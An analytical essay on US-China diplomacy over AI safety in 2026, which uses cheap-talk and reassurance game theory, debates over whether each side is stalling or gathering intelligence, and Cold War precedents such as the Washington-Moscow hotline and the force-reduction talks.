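The climate model also leads to a different agenda than the accident problem does. Xiao thinks that protecting children and helping workers adapt may be the easiest subjects for showing goodwill. Talks on these subjects would give both governments something friendly to announce, but would teach an official in Beijing nothing about how to interpret an intrusion from an American network. Singer would limit the talks to extreme risks, because he wants guardrails against kinds of misuse that neither government can contain alone. If Beijing judges the dialogue by whether it improves the general mood and Washington judges it by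 what it learns about dangerous systems, one government could be satisfied with a meeting that the other considers a waste of time.

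## When does talk change what a suspicious rival believes?

Officials at an AI meeting can claim whatever suits their government, and the other side knows this. Either side learns something from the meeting only if it has a reason to believe what it hears. Since the Cold War, political scientists and economists have used simple mathematical models to work out fairly precisely when a message should change a suspicious listener's mind.

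### Frightened rivals and greedy ones

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis set out two explanations of how rivals end up at war. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. One arms as a precaution, the other takes this for preparation to attack and arms too, and the first then concludes that it was right to worry. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and keeps pushing because it doubts that anyone will resist. The usual examples are 1914 for the spiral and the 1930s for failed deterrence.

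Misperception causes conflict in both models, but they imply opposite policies. Concessions and explanations calm a frightened rival, and threats alarm it. A greedy rival reacts the other way, becoming bolder after concessions or explanations and holding back when threatened. A government that picks the wrong model can cause the war it was trying to prevent.

In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian describes something like a spiral over AI. She writes that the United States increasingly treats Chinese AI as a systemic challenge, and that American-led AI rules are widely seen in China as a way to contain the country. She cites the political theorist John Herz's "security dilemma", in which states acting out of fear often leave everyone less secure. An American who preferred the deterrence model could accept all of this and reply that a country can be both frightened and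 ambitious.

Talks would be very useful if they could show whether a rival is frightened or is waiting for a chance to expand. But a state would describe itself as peaceful in either case.

### How much can costless words convey?

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when the speaker's interests differ somewhat from the listener's, the speaker can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies. More similar interests allow more informative messages.

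Their standard example can be applied to AI. Suppose one government knows how dangerous a new kind of model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, while its rival considers every value equally likely. The rival wants its level of caution to match the danger exactly. The first government wants the rival to be slightly more cautious than that, by an amount b, perhaps because a cautious rival is also a slower competitor. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the rival's actual level of caution and the level that side wanted.

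If b = 0.1 and the rival believed every report, a government that knew the danger to be 0.5 would report 0.6. The rival would learn to subtract 0.1, the government would then add another 0.1, and the numbers would soon become meaningless.

A less precise message can still be credible. Suppose the government says only whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The rival then sets its caution at the middle of the stated range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A government that knows the danger is exactly 0.3 wants a caution of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either response, so it has no preference between the two messages. It does better by saying "below" at any lower danger and "above" at any higher danger, so it has no reason to lie.

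The dividing line is at 1/2 − 2b, so the "below" range shrinks as the bias b grows, and it disappears when b reaches 1/4. From then on, the rival learns nothing from what the government says. When the two sides' interests are closer, the government can use finer categories and still be believed. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, calculate that a bias of 0.04 allows up to four credible categories and a bias of 0.01 allows up to seven. Diplomatic language may therefore have to be vague for the other side to have grounds to believe it.

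Even parties with similar interests may not listen to each other. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games*, a survey of the field, that "babbling" is always a possible outcome of cheap talk, even between parties who want exactly the same thing. If the listener expects empty words and ignores them, the speaker has no reason to choose words with care, so the words are in fact empty. Two governments that both fear runaway AI could hold talks for years in which neither learns anything from what the other says.

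Sobel also shows that cheap talk fails when every kind of speaker wants the same response. In Crawford and Sobel's example, a government that sees little danger wants less caution from its rival than one that sees great danger, and this difference makes the messages informative. Accident notices lack this difference, because attackers and innocent governments both want them believed. Nothing in cheap talk would make attackers send fewer notices, although the earlier power-grid calculation assumed that they did.

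### Ways around the limit

Evidence can persuade a suspicious rival when assurances cannot. Sobel discusses a pianist who can prove, by playing, that she plays at least that well. If speakers can prove the truth and cannot lie, the one with the best news will reveal it, then the one with the next best, and so on, until silence looks like an admission. Under those conditions, a government with computer logs showing that an AI agent escaped by accident would have good reason to hand them over, and one that withheld its logs would look guilty. In practice, however, logs can be forged, and even an innocent government may withhold them to protect secrets they contain. The pianist also cannot prove that she plays no better, since she might be holding back. A laboratory would have the same problem if it wanted to show that its model lacked a dangerous ability.

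Comparisons are sometimes believable when absolute claims are not. Sobel describes work by the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh showing that, under certain conditions, a speaker who would exaggerate each item separately can still credibly rank several items. An official might be unable to say convincingly how much Beijing worries about AI-designed pathogens, but able to say convincingly that it worries about them more than about deepfakes. This is a modest argument for putting more than one item on the agenda.

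An audience can make it harder for a speaker to send a credible message. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) adds witnesses to Crawford and Sobel's model, because speakers also care what onlookers will do. In one of its examples, a bias of δ between two parties becomes δ + δ² when a third party is listening. With a bias of 0.22, a speaker could credibly distinguish between two cases in private, but a witness would raise the bias to about 0.27, and the speaker could then convey nothing.

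### How much trust does cooperation need?

Suppose that talks have told each side something, but not enough to remove its doubts. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asks when two states in this position can still reassure each other. In a game of the kind he uses, each state either cooperates, for example by reporting its own AI failures honestly, or defects, by hiding them while exploiting whatever the other reports. A trustworthy state might value the results as follows:

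| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **It cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **It defects** | 2 | 1 |

A trustworthy state would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it. An untrustworthy state gets a higher payoff from exploitation, say 4 instead of 2, so it defects whatever it expects the other state to do.

Let p be the probability that the other side is trustworthy and will cooperate. On average, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3p is at least 1 + p, so p must be at least 50%.

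A trustworthy state that is only 40% sure of its rival defects, even though it would prefer to cooperate. If its rival is equally trustworthy and equally doubtful, both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is a simple case of Jervis's spiral, and it happens without either state miscalculating. The threshold also depends on how bad it would be to be exploited. If the payoff for being exploited were −3 instead of 0, the state would need to be 80% sure of the other side. Governments that regard leadership in AI as vital to their security will probably need a high level of confidence before they cooperate.

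### Steps that a hostile state would not take

Talks can move a state across the threshold if they lead to the right kind of action. Suppose the observing state is 40% confident that its rival is trustworthy, and the rival then takes some cooperative step, such as letting foreign engineers test one of its models. Suppose too that 90% of trustworthy states would take this step and 30% of untrustworthy ones would. By Bayes' rule, the observer's confidence becomes:

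P(trustworthy, given the step) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.67

A 67% chance that the rival is trustworthy is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If trustworthy and untrustworthy states were equally likely to take the step, the estimate would have stayed at 40%, however favourable the press coverage. The leaders' statement in Lima on nuclear weapons probably comes close to this case, because even a very aggressive government would want to keep control of its own arsenal.

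The observer's starting belief also matters. The same step would bring an observer who began at 25% to the 50% threshold for cooperating, but one who began at 10% would reach only 25% and would need a second, independent step of equal weight. Overcoming deep mistrust therefore takes a series of steps, which is a reason to hold more than one meeting.

An act can reassure a suspicious rival only if hostile states are less likely than friendly ones to do it. Such an act is called a costly signal, meaning that a hostile state would lose too much by imitating it. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applies the idea to Mikhail Gorbachev, whose concessions in the late 1980s would have brought the Soviet Union real losses if the West had exploited them.

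Scholars known as offensive realists doubt that such steps are usually available. They argue that any concession large enough to convince a rival is too dangerous to offer, so prudent states assume the worst about each other. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This is evidence against the claim that reassurance cannot work at all, but it is little evidence of how large a concession Washington or Beijing would need to make over AI, where the most convincing gestures, such as opening a leading laboratory to inspection, would also give away the most.

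### Where the costs come from

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make a message costly. They can sink costs, which means incurring them up front whatever happens next, as a government does when it mobilises troops. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment, which brings a cost only if they break it and voters or other domestic audiences punish them. The economist Thomas Schelling had developed the idea of tying one's own hands in the 1950s to explain how the United States could credibly threaten to fight for distant allies, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*.

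Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies Fearon's distinction to institutions, which can create commitments or serve as costly signals. A standing AI dialogue could do a little of each. Staffing an office around the clock sinks a small cost, but a hostile state could easily afford it. A published duty to report serious incidents would tie a government's hands more tightly, because it would have to explain itself if it hid one.

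Tied hands require both governments to publish the promise. Beijing could ignore the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which it never published, without breaking a public commitment. China's leaders also face no elections, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much a broken promise would hurt them at home. The need for publicity is in some tension with the model of witnesses, because an audience makes promises more binding but can make frank descriptions of a problem less believable. This suggests announcing commitments publicly and discussing failures in private.

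### A reputation for honesty

Private diplomacy is what economists call cheap talk, because the words themselves have no direct consequences for the speaker, but two political scientists have explained why a rival might still believe it. In *The Might of the Pen* (2003), Anne Sartori models diplomacy as cheap talk between states that deal with each other repeatedly, with no final round. In her model, a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate in the near future and less often gets what it wants, so states have a reason to protect a reputation for honesty.

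A government has more to lose by lying when further meetings are likely. Suppose a lie would gain it 5 points today but lose it 1 point at every later meeting, because it would no longer be believed. If each meeting has a 90% chance of leading to another, the government can expect nine more, so it would lose more than it gained by lying. If the chance is 50%, it can expect only one more, and lying would leave it better off. Honesty is the better choice only if the chance is above five in six. These figures are invented, but they show why one more exchange does less to discourage lying than a schedule of talks that both sides expect to last.

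They also assume that the rival always discovers the lie. If the rival discovered it only half the time, the expected loss from lying would fall from 9 to 4.5 even in the first case, which is less than the gain. The assumption is a serious weakness when applied to AI, because investigators may never establish whether an AI agent broke into a network by accident.

Speakers may also need a reward for honesty. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies repeated conversations in Crawford and Sobel's setting and looks for arrangements that the parties would not later want to renegotiate. In these arrangements, the listener responds to the truth with a compromise that favours its own interests but gives the speaker something. By analogy, a government that admits to a dangerous failure might expect a milder response than if the other side had found out alone.

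### Why a private threat can be informative

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) finds that a private threat can be credible because it is risky to make, whether or not a lie would be caught. The paper notes that states often respond to a state they come to see as hostile by building arms, changing allies or even striking first. A diplomat who makes a private threat therefore risks that the other government may start preparing against it. A state that cared little about the issue would not want to provoke those preparations, so the other government can infer that the threatening state does care. Trager's later review, *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* (2016), treats the difficulty of credible communication between adversaries as the central concern of one of the two main traditions in research on diplomacy.

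This argument gives much better reason to believe some private messages about AI than others. If a Chinese official said in confidence that Beijing would treat an AI-driven attack on its power grid as an act of war, American planners would have good reason to take the warning seriously, because Beijing would know it might prompt them to build up their own forces. A private assurance that an incident was an accident carries no such risk, because the speaker gains if the listener believes it.

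An admission is only partly believable. A government that says "the agent came from one of our companies" gives up the chance to deny responsibility, so that part is credible. The claim that nobody intended the damage is less so, because a government that did intend it would say the same. An incident channel might therefore be quite good at establishing where a rogue system came from and how to stop it, but much worse at establishing why it was there.

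### Do people cooperate more after talking?

People in laboratory experiments trust cheap talk more than they should in theory. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments notes that subjects share less information when the speaker's and listener's interests differ, but often still share more than Crawford and Sobel's model predicts.

Many experiments have tested the effect of talk in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, where each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, reviewed 35 years of these experiments and concluded that pure self-interest usually could not explain the results. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reported in 1998 that, in Sally's review, face-to-face talk before a one-off game raised cooperation by more than 45 percentage points on average.

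Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 results and found that communication increased cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions of psychology. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion, which resembles a meeting of delegations, and 0.46 for written messages, which resemble an alert sent through an incident channel.

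Another experiment suggests why seeing a partner's face matters. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) found that communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attributed about 41 of those points, or roughly 74%, to "type recognition", meaning that players used the conversation to judge how cooperative their partner was and acted on that judgement.

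That finding is also a good reason not to apply these results to governments. A laboratory subject judges the person who will make the choice, but an American diplomat in Geneva or New York can judge only the Chinese diplomat, who speaks from instructions and will not decide whether to conceal a failed model. Leaders do meet face to face, but they are practised at seeming sincere, and their ministries may not do what the leaders promised. Subjects also usually play for small sums against strangers with whom they have no history of spying or broken agreements, and misplaced trust costs them a few dollars at most. Governments employ people to imagine how the other side might be lying. The experiments show that talk can create cooperation among individuals where a theory of pure self-interest predicts none, which is a reason to be less confident of that theory, but they do not give a usable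 estimate of how much AI talks would change the behaviour of two states.

### When talk makes mistrust worse

A broken promise lowers trust by the same calculation that shows a cooperative step raising it. Suppose 90% of trustworthy states would keep a promise and 30% of untrustworthy ones would. An observer who sees a state break a promise, and who had put the chance that it was trustworthy at 40%, should lower that estimate to about 9%. Without a promise, the estimate would have stayed at 40%. Making a promise that a government cannot keep, or that its companies and agencies will not keep for it, is therefore worse than making none. American officials later drew this kind of lesson from the 2015 agreement with China on commercial cyber theft.

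A promise can also appear broken because the two sides understood it differently. Suppose a trustworthy government keeps its word as it understands it, but its rival defines the terms more broadly and so would see a breach 40% of the time instead of 10%. After an apparent breach, a rival that knew about the confusion would lower its estimate that the government is trustworthy from 40% to about 28%. A rival that didn't know would again lower it to 9%, which is much too suspicious of an honest partner. The September documents don't define "incident", and Bessent has given varying accounts of the Shenzhen understanding, so this kind of error could easily occur.

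The two governments may even mean different things by "trust". Xiao writes that in Western security practice it tends to be something that rules and transparency can gradually build, while in Chinese diplomacy it is more often a condition for cooperating at all. If American officials proposed exchanging safety data to build trust, Chinese officials could see this as a demand for secrets by a country that has not yet earned them. The Americans might then take a refusal as evidence that China has something to hide. Xiao considers "strategic mutual trust" over AI unrealistic for now, and thinks limited technical cooperation should aim only to make miscalculation less likely.

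Talk can also raise mistrust by accurately revealing a rival's intentions. A delegation might refuse every reasonable request for evidence, or show through its questions that it had come only to find weaknesses in the other side's systems. Its counterparts would rightly go home more suspicious. Learning that a rival fits Jervis's deterrence model is useful, but it would make the relationship more predictable without making it friendlier.

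## Are the talks used for signalling, delay or advantage?

Governments sometimes hold talks without wanting an agreement. A meeting can make a leader look responsible, give a ministry an excuse to put off a decision, or help a government find out what the other side knows. American and Chinese sceptics each suspect the other country's government of using the AI talks in these ways.

### The American case against Beijing

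Chris McGuire led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, after working on arms control with Russia at the State Department. Shortly before the May summit, he argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith. He accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used an AI model to build a biological weapon, and that the two countries will eventually have to cooperate to prevent it. But he thinks the Chinese government worries much more about falling further behind the United States, which he estimated was eight months ahead, and so sees safety talks as a way to get American technology. He cites the Chinese delegation's complaints about chips in Geneva, the smuggling of chips into China, and "distillation", which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

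McGuire also argues that nobody could verify an agreement limiting Chinese AI, and that Beijing would probably break it. He doesn't regard the Lima statement as a precedent, because he thinks nuclear launch is probably the only military use of AI that both governments would give up. His objection about verification applies much less to an exchange of testing methods, since each side can examine what it receives. It partly applies to an incident channel, because neither government would know about accidents the other didn't report.

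McGuire's remedy is "maximum pressure", in which the United States would close the loopholes in its export controls. He estimates that this would extend its lead to 18 or 24 months. He argues that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep its own promises for fear of being caught. In the meantime, he would allow a dialogue if it dealt only with safety and excluded export controls.

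China's nuclear record suggests that a weaker China would probably not be more willing to negotiate. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, points out that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating while it is behind, and he expects it to treat AI the same way. China has had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States for six decades, and McGuire himself says it has long refused substantive arms control. McGuire may still be right that a large American lead in AI would frighten Beijing more than nuclear inferiority did.

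American officials also disagree about how much Beijing wanted the talks. McGuire writes that Beijing had long sought an AI safety dialogue. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on the same council, remembers getting a "cold shoulder" from Beijing. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he said the Biden administration had to push hard before Beijing concluded that talks had little downside. They may be describing different periods, but if Beijing had seen the talks as a route to American technology, it should have needed less persuading.

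A related worry is that Beijing will claim to be behind in order to win larger concessions. The Los Angeles Times report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this as a pattern, one that many in Washington now believe China followed when it joined the World Trade Organization. Even at Anthropic, which favours diplomacy, some people feared that Beijing would use its disadvantage to entangle American companies.

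### Is China's concern about safety genuine?

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, another former State Department adviser, thinks Chinese concern about AI safety is performative. If he is right, Chinese officials talk about runaway AI to make China look responsible and would do little about it if nobody were watching.

A milder version of this view has some support. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment concluded in 2025 that the government probably backed China's new AI safety body mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. The vocabulary is also ambiguous. When Xi called in July for "secure and controllable" AI, he could have meant protecting users or, as Kimmel notes, protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that apparent agreement between Chinese and Western developers about catastrophic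 risk should not obscure AI's strategic importance to China.

But much of China's AI safety work is domestic and would impress few foreigners. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie told ChinaTalk that the 2024 version of a Chinese framework for AI risks contained very little about safety, and that the 2025 version gave more prominence to misuse and loss of control. People involved told him that the government had put these subjects on its agenda but had not decided its position on them. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that the monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Companies have done less, and only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any model they released over the past year.

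AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined more than 60 mainland media sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. The Chinese summaries were mostly credible and conveyed the urgency of the originals, though they often avoided discussing rivalry with the United States and Communist Party control. Press coverage is only indirect evidence of what leaders believe, but taken together, these findings seem more consistent with a government that is still undecided than with one that is insincere.

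Official concern can also become genuine over time. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese policymakers now sincerely believe climate change is dangerous, and that the turning point came in the late 2000s. He thinks AI safety could follow a similar course if policymakers come to see it as a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand.

### Chinese fears of containment

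Chinese sceptics of the talks suspect that Americans will use safety as a reason to hold China back. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "naturally view" any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". Thorbecke reports that before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. She traces the fear to Washington's habit of citing national security when it blacklists Chinese companies or restricts exports to them. In July, Xi had opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

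Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, gave this suspicion fresh support in September. In an essay, he called for slower AI development and cooperation with China on safety, but he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress and keep its limits on chip sales. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the proposals a "Cold War playbook". McGuire's plan would confirm the same suspicion, since he recommends talking about safety while using export controls to push China further behind.

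This fear could explain some of what happened in Geneva without any bad faith on China's part. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation had dismissed runaway AI as an academic question and turned to export controls. A Chinese official who agreed that the most advanced models were extremely dangerous would have strengthened the American case for denying China the chips to build them.

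Despite its suspicion, Beijing has not refused to talk. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. China has repeatedly shown it is open to international talks on AI safety, according to a commentary from Tsinghua University.

### Talks as a source of intelligence

Both sides can learn things in the talks that they may later use against each other. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, sees this as a reason to attend. In remarks that Chow reported, she said that Americans learn from dialogue where Chinese AI is going and what has failed. If the United States refused to talk, she added, it would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

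Other Americans object when China does the same. Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council, also a former State Department official, said in *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (Axios, 2026) that Beijing had used the Biden-era meetings mainly "to gather information about the United States". She also complained that it often sent diplomats who knew little about AI. Those diplomats would have struggled to collect technical secrets, but they could have learned a good deal about American policy. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor that a new dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

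Even a well-meant exchange could leak useful information. Sheehan warns that learning how to test a model for a dangerous ability may indirectly help engineers build that ability. He still favours sharing fairly general information about tests, because Chinese laboratories do much less testing for extreme risks than American ones, and their models could cause harm outside China.

A stabilising dialogue is meant to produce some of this learning. Knowing who in Beijing would handle a runaway model helps American officials predict how China would behave in an accident, but knowing which Chinese networks such a model could disable would be useful for an attack. Chu's remark covers both kinds of knowledge, so an interest in intelligence may keep the talks going while making each side more guarded.

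### Reasons to talk and do nothing

Kimmel suggests that both governments may want to talk without achieving anything. They may need something friendly to put in a summit document that otherwise records quarrels. They may want to look like responsible powers, or to slow the development of binding rules. Long negotiations also protect the status quo, which China almost certainly wants in some fields.

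The timing of the 2026 announcements fits signalling. ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* argued that Xi was withholding concessions until September, when Trump would most need successes before the midterm elections. The September summit produced a dialogue and a channel on paper, but neither side agreed to slow anything down, as Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same.

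### The force-reduction talks of 1973 to 1989

Long-running Cold War talks on troop cuts in Europe served to delay American withdrawals. In the late 1960s Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the U.S. Senate, began pressing to withdraw many of the roughly 300,000 American troops in Europe. Western European governments and the Nixon administration opposed him. NATO had proposed to the Soviet bloc in 1968 that both sides cut their forces, so Mansfield's opponents could argue that it would be foolish to withdraw troops without waiting to see what Moscow might offer in return. In May 1971 the Senate was about to vote on his amendment to halve the force when the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, publicly invited the West to negotiate. Five days later, senators rejected the amendment 61 to 36.

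The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions opened in Vienna in October 1973 and covered forces in West Germany and the Benelux countries on one side, and in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other. Moscow took part partly because it wanted Western governments to attend a separate conference on European security. NATO governments wanted above all to prevent a one-sided American withdrawal, and also hoped to reduce the Soviet bloc's advantage in numbers. They proposed that each alliance reduce its ground troops to about 700,000, which would have required much larger cuts in the East. The Soviet side proposed roughly equal cuts, which would have preserved its advantage.

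In 1976 the eastern governments said they had about 805,000 ground troops in the area, about 150,000 fewer than NATO had counted. Two years later they accepted the principle of equal ceilings, but the two sides still disagreed about how many soldiers the East would have to remove to reach them, and about inspections. The talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty, and the American force in Europe was about as large as it had been at the start.

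Negotiations on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe began the following month, and 22 states signed it in November 1990. The negotiators kept the idea of equal ceilings from the failed talks, but they limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, which are easier to count, instead of trying to settle the old argument about soldiers. Many officials also had years of practice from those talks in arguing about definitions and inspections. The idea and the experience were useful, but Gorbachev made the treaty possible by accepting intrusive inspections and much larger cuts on the Soviet side. He had also announced in December 1988 that he would withdraw tens of thousands of troops from Eastern Europe without waiting for a treaty.

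NATO governments used force-reduction talks with the Soviet Union to put off critics at home. They had little success in restraining the Soviet army during the negotiations, but more in restraining the U.S. Senate.

### When delay would pay

Prolonging talks benefits a government only if someone else holds off on some action while they continue. If tighter chip controls would widen the American lead from eight months to 18, as McGuire's figures suggest, talks that persuaded Washington to postpone them indefinitely would save China from falling another ten months behind. China would gain no time from talks that left the controls on schedule, even if they lasted for years.

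So far, the talks have not visibly restrained Washington. Lee reports that Trump still intended to outpace China after the September summit, and the Commerce Department tightened chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting. This evidence is incomplete because outsiders cannot see measures that officials considered and shelved.

The United States could also gain from delay. In October, Jake Sullivan put the US lead in AI at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). A government that believes it is ahead and wants to stay there has reason to put off binding limits, and a dialogue lets it say it is dealing with the risks.

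Both presidents may also be using the talks to put off demands from domestic critics or foreign governments, as NATO governments did in the 1970s. In the weeks before the September summit, several leaders of American AI companies called for slower development, and Beijing and Trump both rejected the idea. The new dialogue gave the presidents something to offer people who wanted them to do more, though no public evidence shows that anyone dropped a demand because of it.

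A modest agenda leaves less room for stalling. In his research for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan recommends "AI safety in parallel". He expects each country to take precautions out of self-interest and has little hope for bargains in which each holds back only if the other does. Under this approach, neither government would gain much by stalling, because the other would not be waiting for it to act.

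### Telling stalling from slow good faith

A government that is stalling wants the talks to continue without producing anything, while one acting slowly in good faith wants a result but is cautious, undecided or badly organised. The two may behave the same way at a first meeting, but their conduct should diverge over several meetings.

| What to watch | More likely if a government is stalling | More likely if it is slow but sincere |
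|---|---|---|
| Cheap steps, such as naming a contact office | Officials keep finding new reasons to postpone them | Officials complete them between meetings |
| Points already settled | Its delegation reopens them | Its delegation builds on them |
| The other side's own policies | It asks for a freeze until the talks finish | It keeps talking without a freeze |
| Its delegation | Specialists stay away as the agenda becomes technical | Specialists join as the agenda becomes technical |
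| Safety work at home | Activity rises before summits and then stops | Activity continues when no summit is near |

The record from 2024 contains little evidence that China was stalling. Its delegation's conduct in Geneva looks bad, but a government trying to delay should have wanted a second round, and the two sides arranged none. Beijing is also not solely to blame for the gap of more than two years that followed. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found little interest. Gewirtz says the new administration "didn't even want it".

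Sullivan believes that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, were convinced in principle that the two countries had to cooperate. He thinks they felt less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process, but that their urgency has since increased. He has an interest in presenting his own diplomacy as a promising start, but his account is a fair description of negotiating slowly in good faith, and he has also said that Beijing sees American offers as traps.

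The 2026 record is harder to read. Hart judges Beijing's seriousness by whether it sends technical experts. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, who also handle trade, led the New York talks, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Months earlier, China had suggested an AI channel led by Bessent and one of its vice finance ministers, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. Expectations were low because neither ministry specialises in AI. On Hart's test, Washington looks no more serious than Beijing. There is also an innocent explanation for using the trade negotiators, who already knew each other and had meetings planned.

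The incident channel may soon provide better evidence. Nearly eight weeks after the September summit, EconoTimes noted that the two governments had still not publicly settled who would staff it. That is a short time for two large bureaucracies, and they may have named people without announcing it. But if another round of talks passes and neither government can say whom the other should call, bureaucratic slowness will be a much less convincing explanation.

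## What did hotlines and arms control achieve between Washington and Moscow?

The United States formally proposed a direct line between the American and Soviet leaders in April 1962, and the Soviet Union offered its own draft that summer, but the negotiations stalled. In October the two countries came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and their leaders had to manage the crisis through existing channels.

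Messages between Washington and Moscow travelled very slowly during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent a long letter offering a way out. The full text took nearly twelve hours to reach the State Department from the American embassy in Moscow. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled giving coded cables to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. On 28 October, Khrushchev had his final answer read out on Moscow radio to save time.

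The two governments agreed on a hotline in June 1963. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* describes two teletype circuits. One ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the other by radio through Tangier. Each side typed in its own language, and messages arrived within minutes. The governments decided against a telephone because leaders speaking directly would depend on hurried translation and have little time to think.

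### Six days of messages in 1967

Washington and Moscow first used the hotline in an international crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 20 messages in six days, according to the Office of the Historian's *217. Editorial Note*, part of the State Department's official record. Simon and Simon (2017) examined each message in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* and found that Moscow had used the line to reassure, stall and threaten.

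The reassurance worked best on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. American military movements in response could have looked like an intervention in the war, so Johnson told Kosygin what had happened. Kosygin, who had not yet heard about the attack, passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. An AI incident channel would serve a similar purpose.

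Kosygin could also check some of what Johnson said. Earlier that week, Johnson had complained about Soviet press reports that American planes were fighting for Israel, and reminded Kosygin that "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked the crews of its ships in the Mediterranean, who had seen no such flights, and the reports stopped. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the crews had said, so American diplomats kept denying an accusation that Moscow had already dropped.

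Kosygin's opening message on 5 June was less helpful. It called for an end to the fighting without proposing how to end it, and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan were already involved. Simon and Simon suspect Soviet leaders had drafted it before the war to gain time for the Arab armies, though the evidence is circumstantial. On 10 June, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin threatened to take all necessary actions, "including military". Johnson's replies contained no threat, but he ordered the American fleet closer to Syria, where Soviet crews could see it. The two men exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, and the fighting ended that day.

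The hotline could carry messages faster than the governments using it could act. On 6 June, Kosygin sent a message about ten hours after the Soviet leadership had apparently settled its contents. By then, negotiators at the United Nations had reached an impasse, which the message did nothing to resolve. On 10 June, a Soviet intelligence officer had lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but he learned this too late to affect the leaders' exchange. Leaders who answer within minutes may lack information that would have changed their answer.

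The two governments improved the hotline several times. They agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits, which began working in 1978, and in 1984 to add a fax link, which began working in 1986. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which either side used the hotline during the Cold War.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The two navies posed a different problem, because their captains could start a crisis without their leaders' knowledge. In the 1960s the Soviet navy expanded from coastal waters into the oceans, where it met the American navy more often. Ships on both sides "shouldered" each other, shone lights at each other's bridges and disrupted exercises. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while flying dangerously low past the aircraft carrier USS *Essex* off Norway. The United States proposed talks that year, and the Soviet Union accepted in late 1970.

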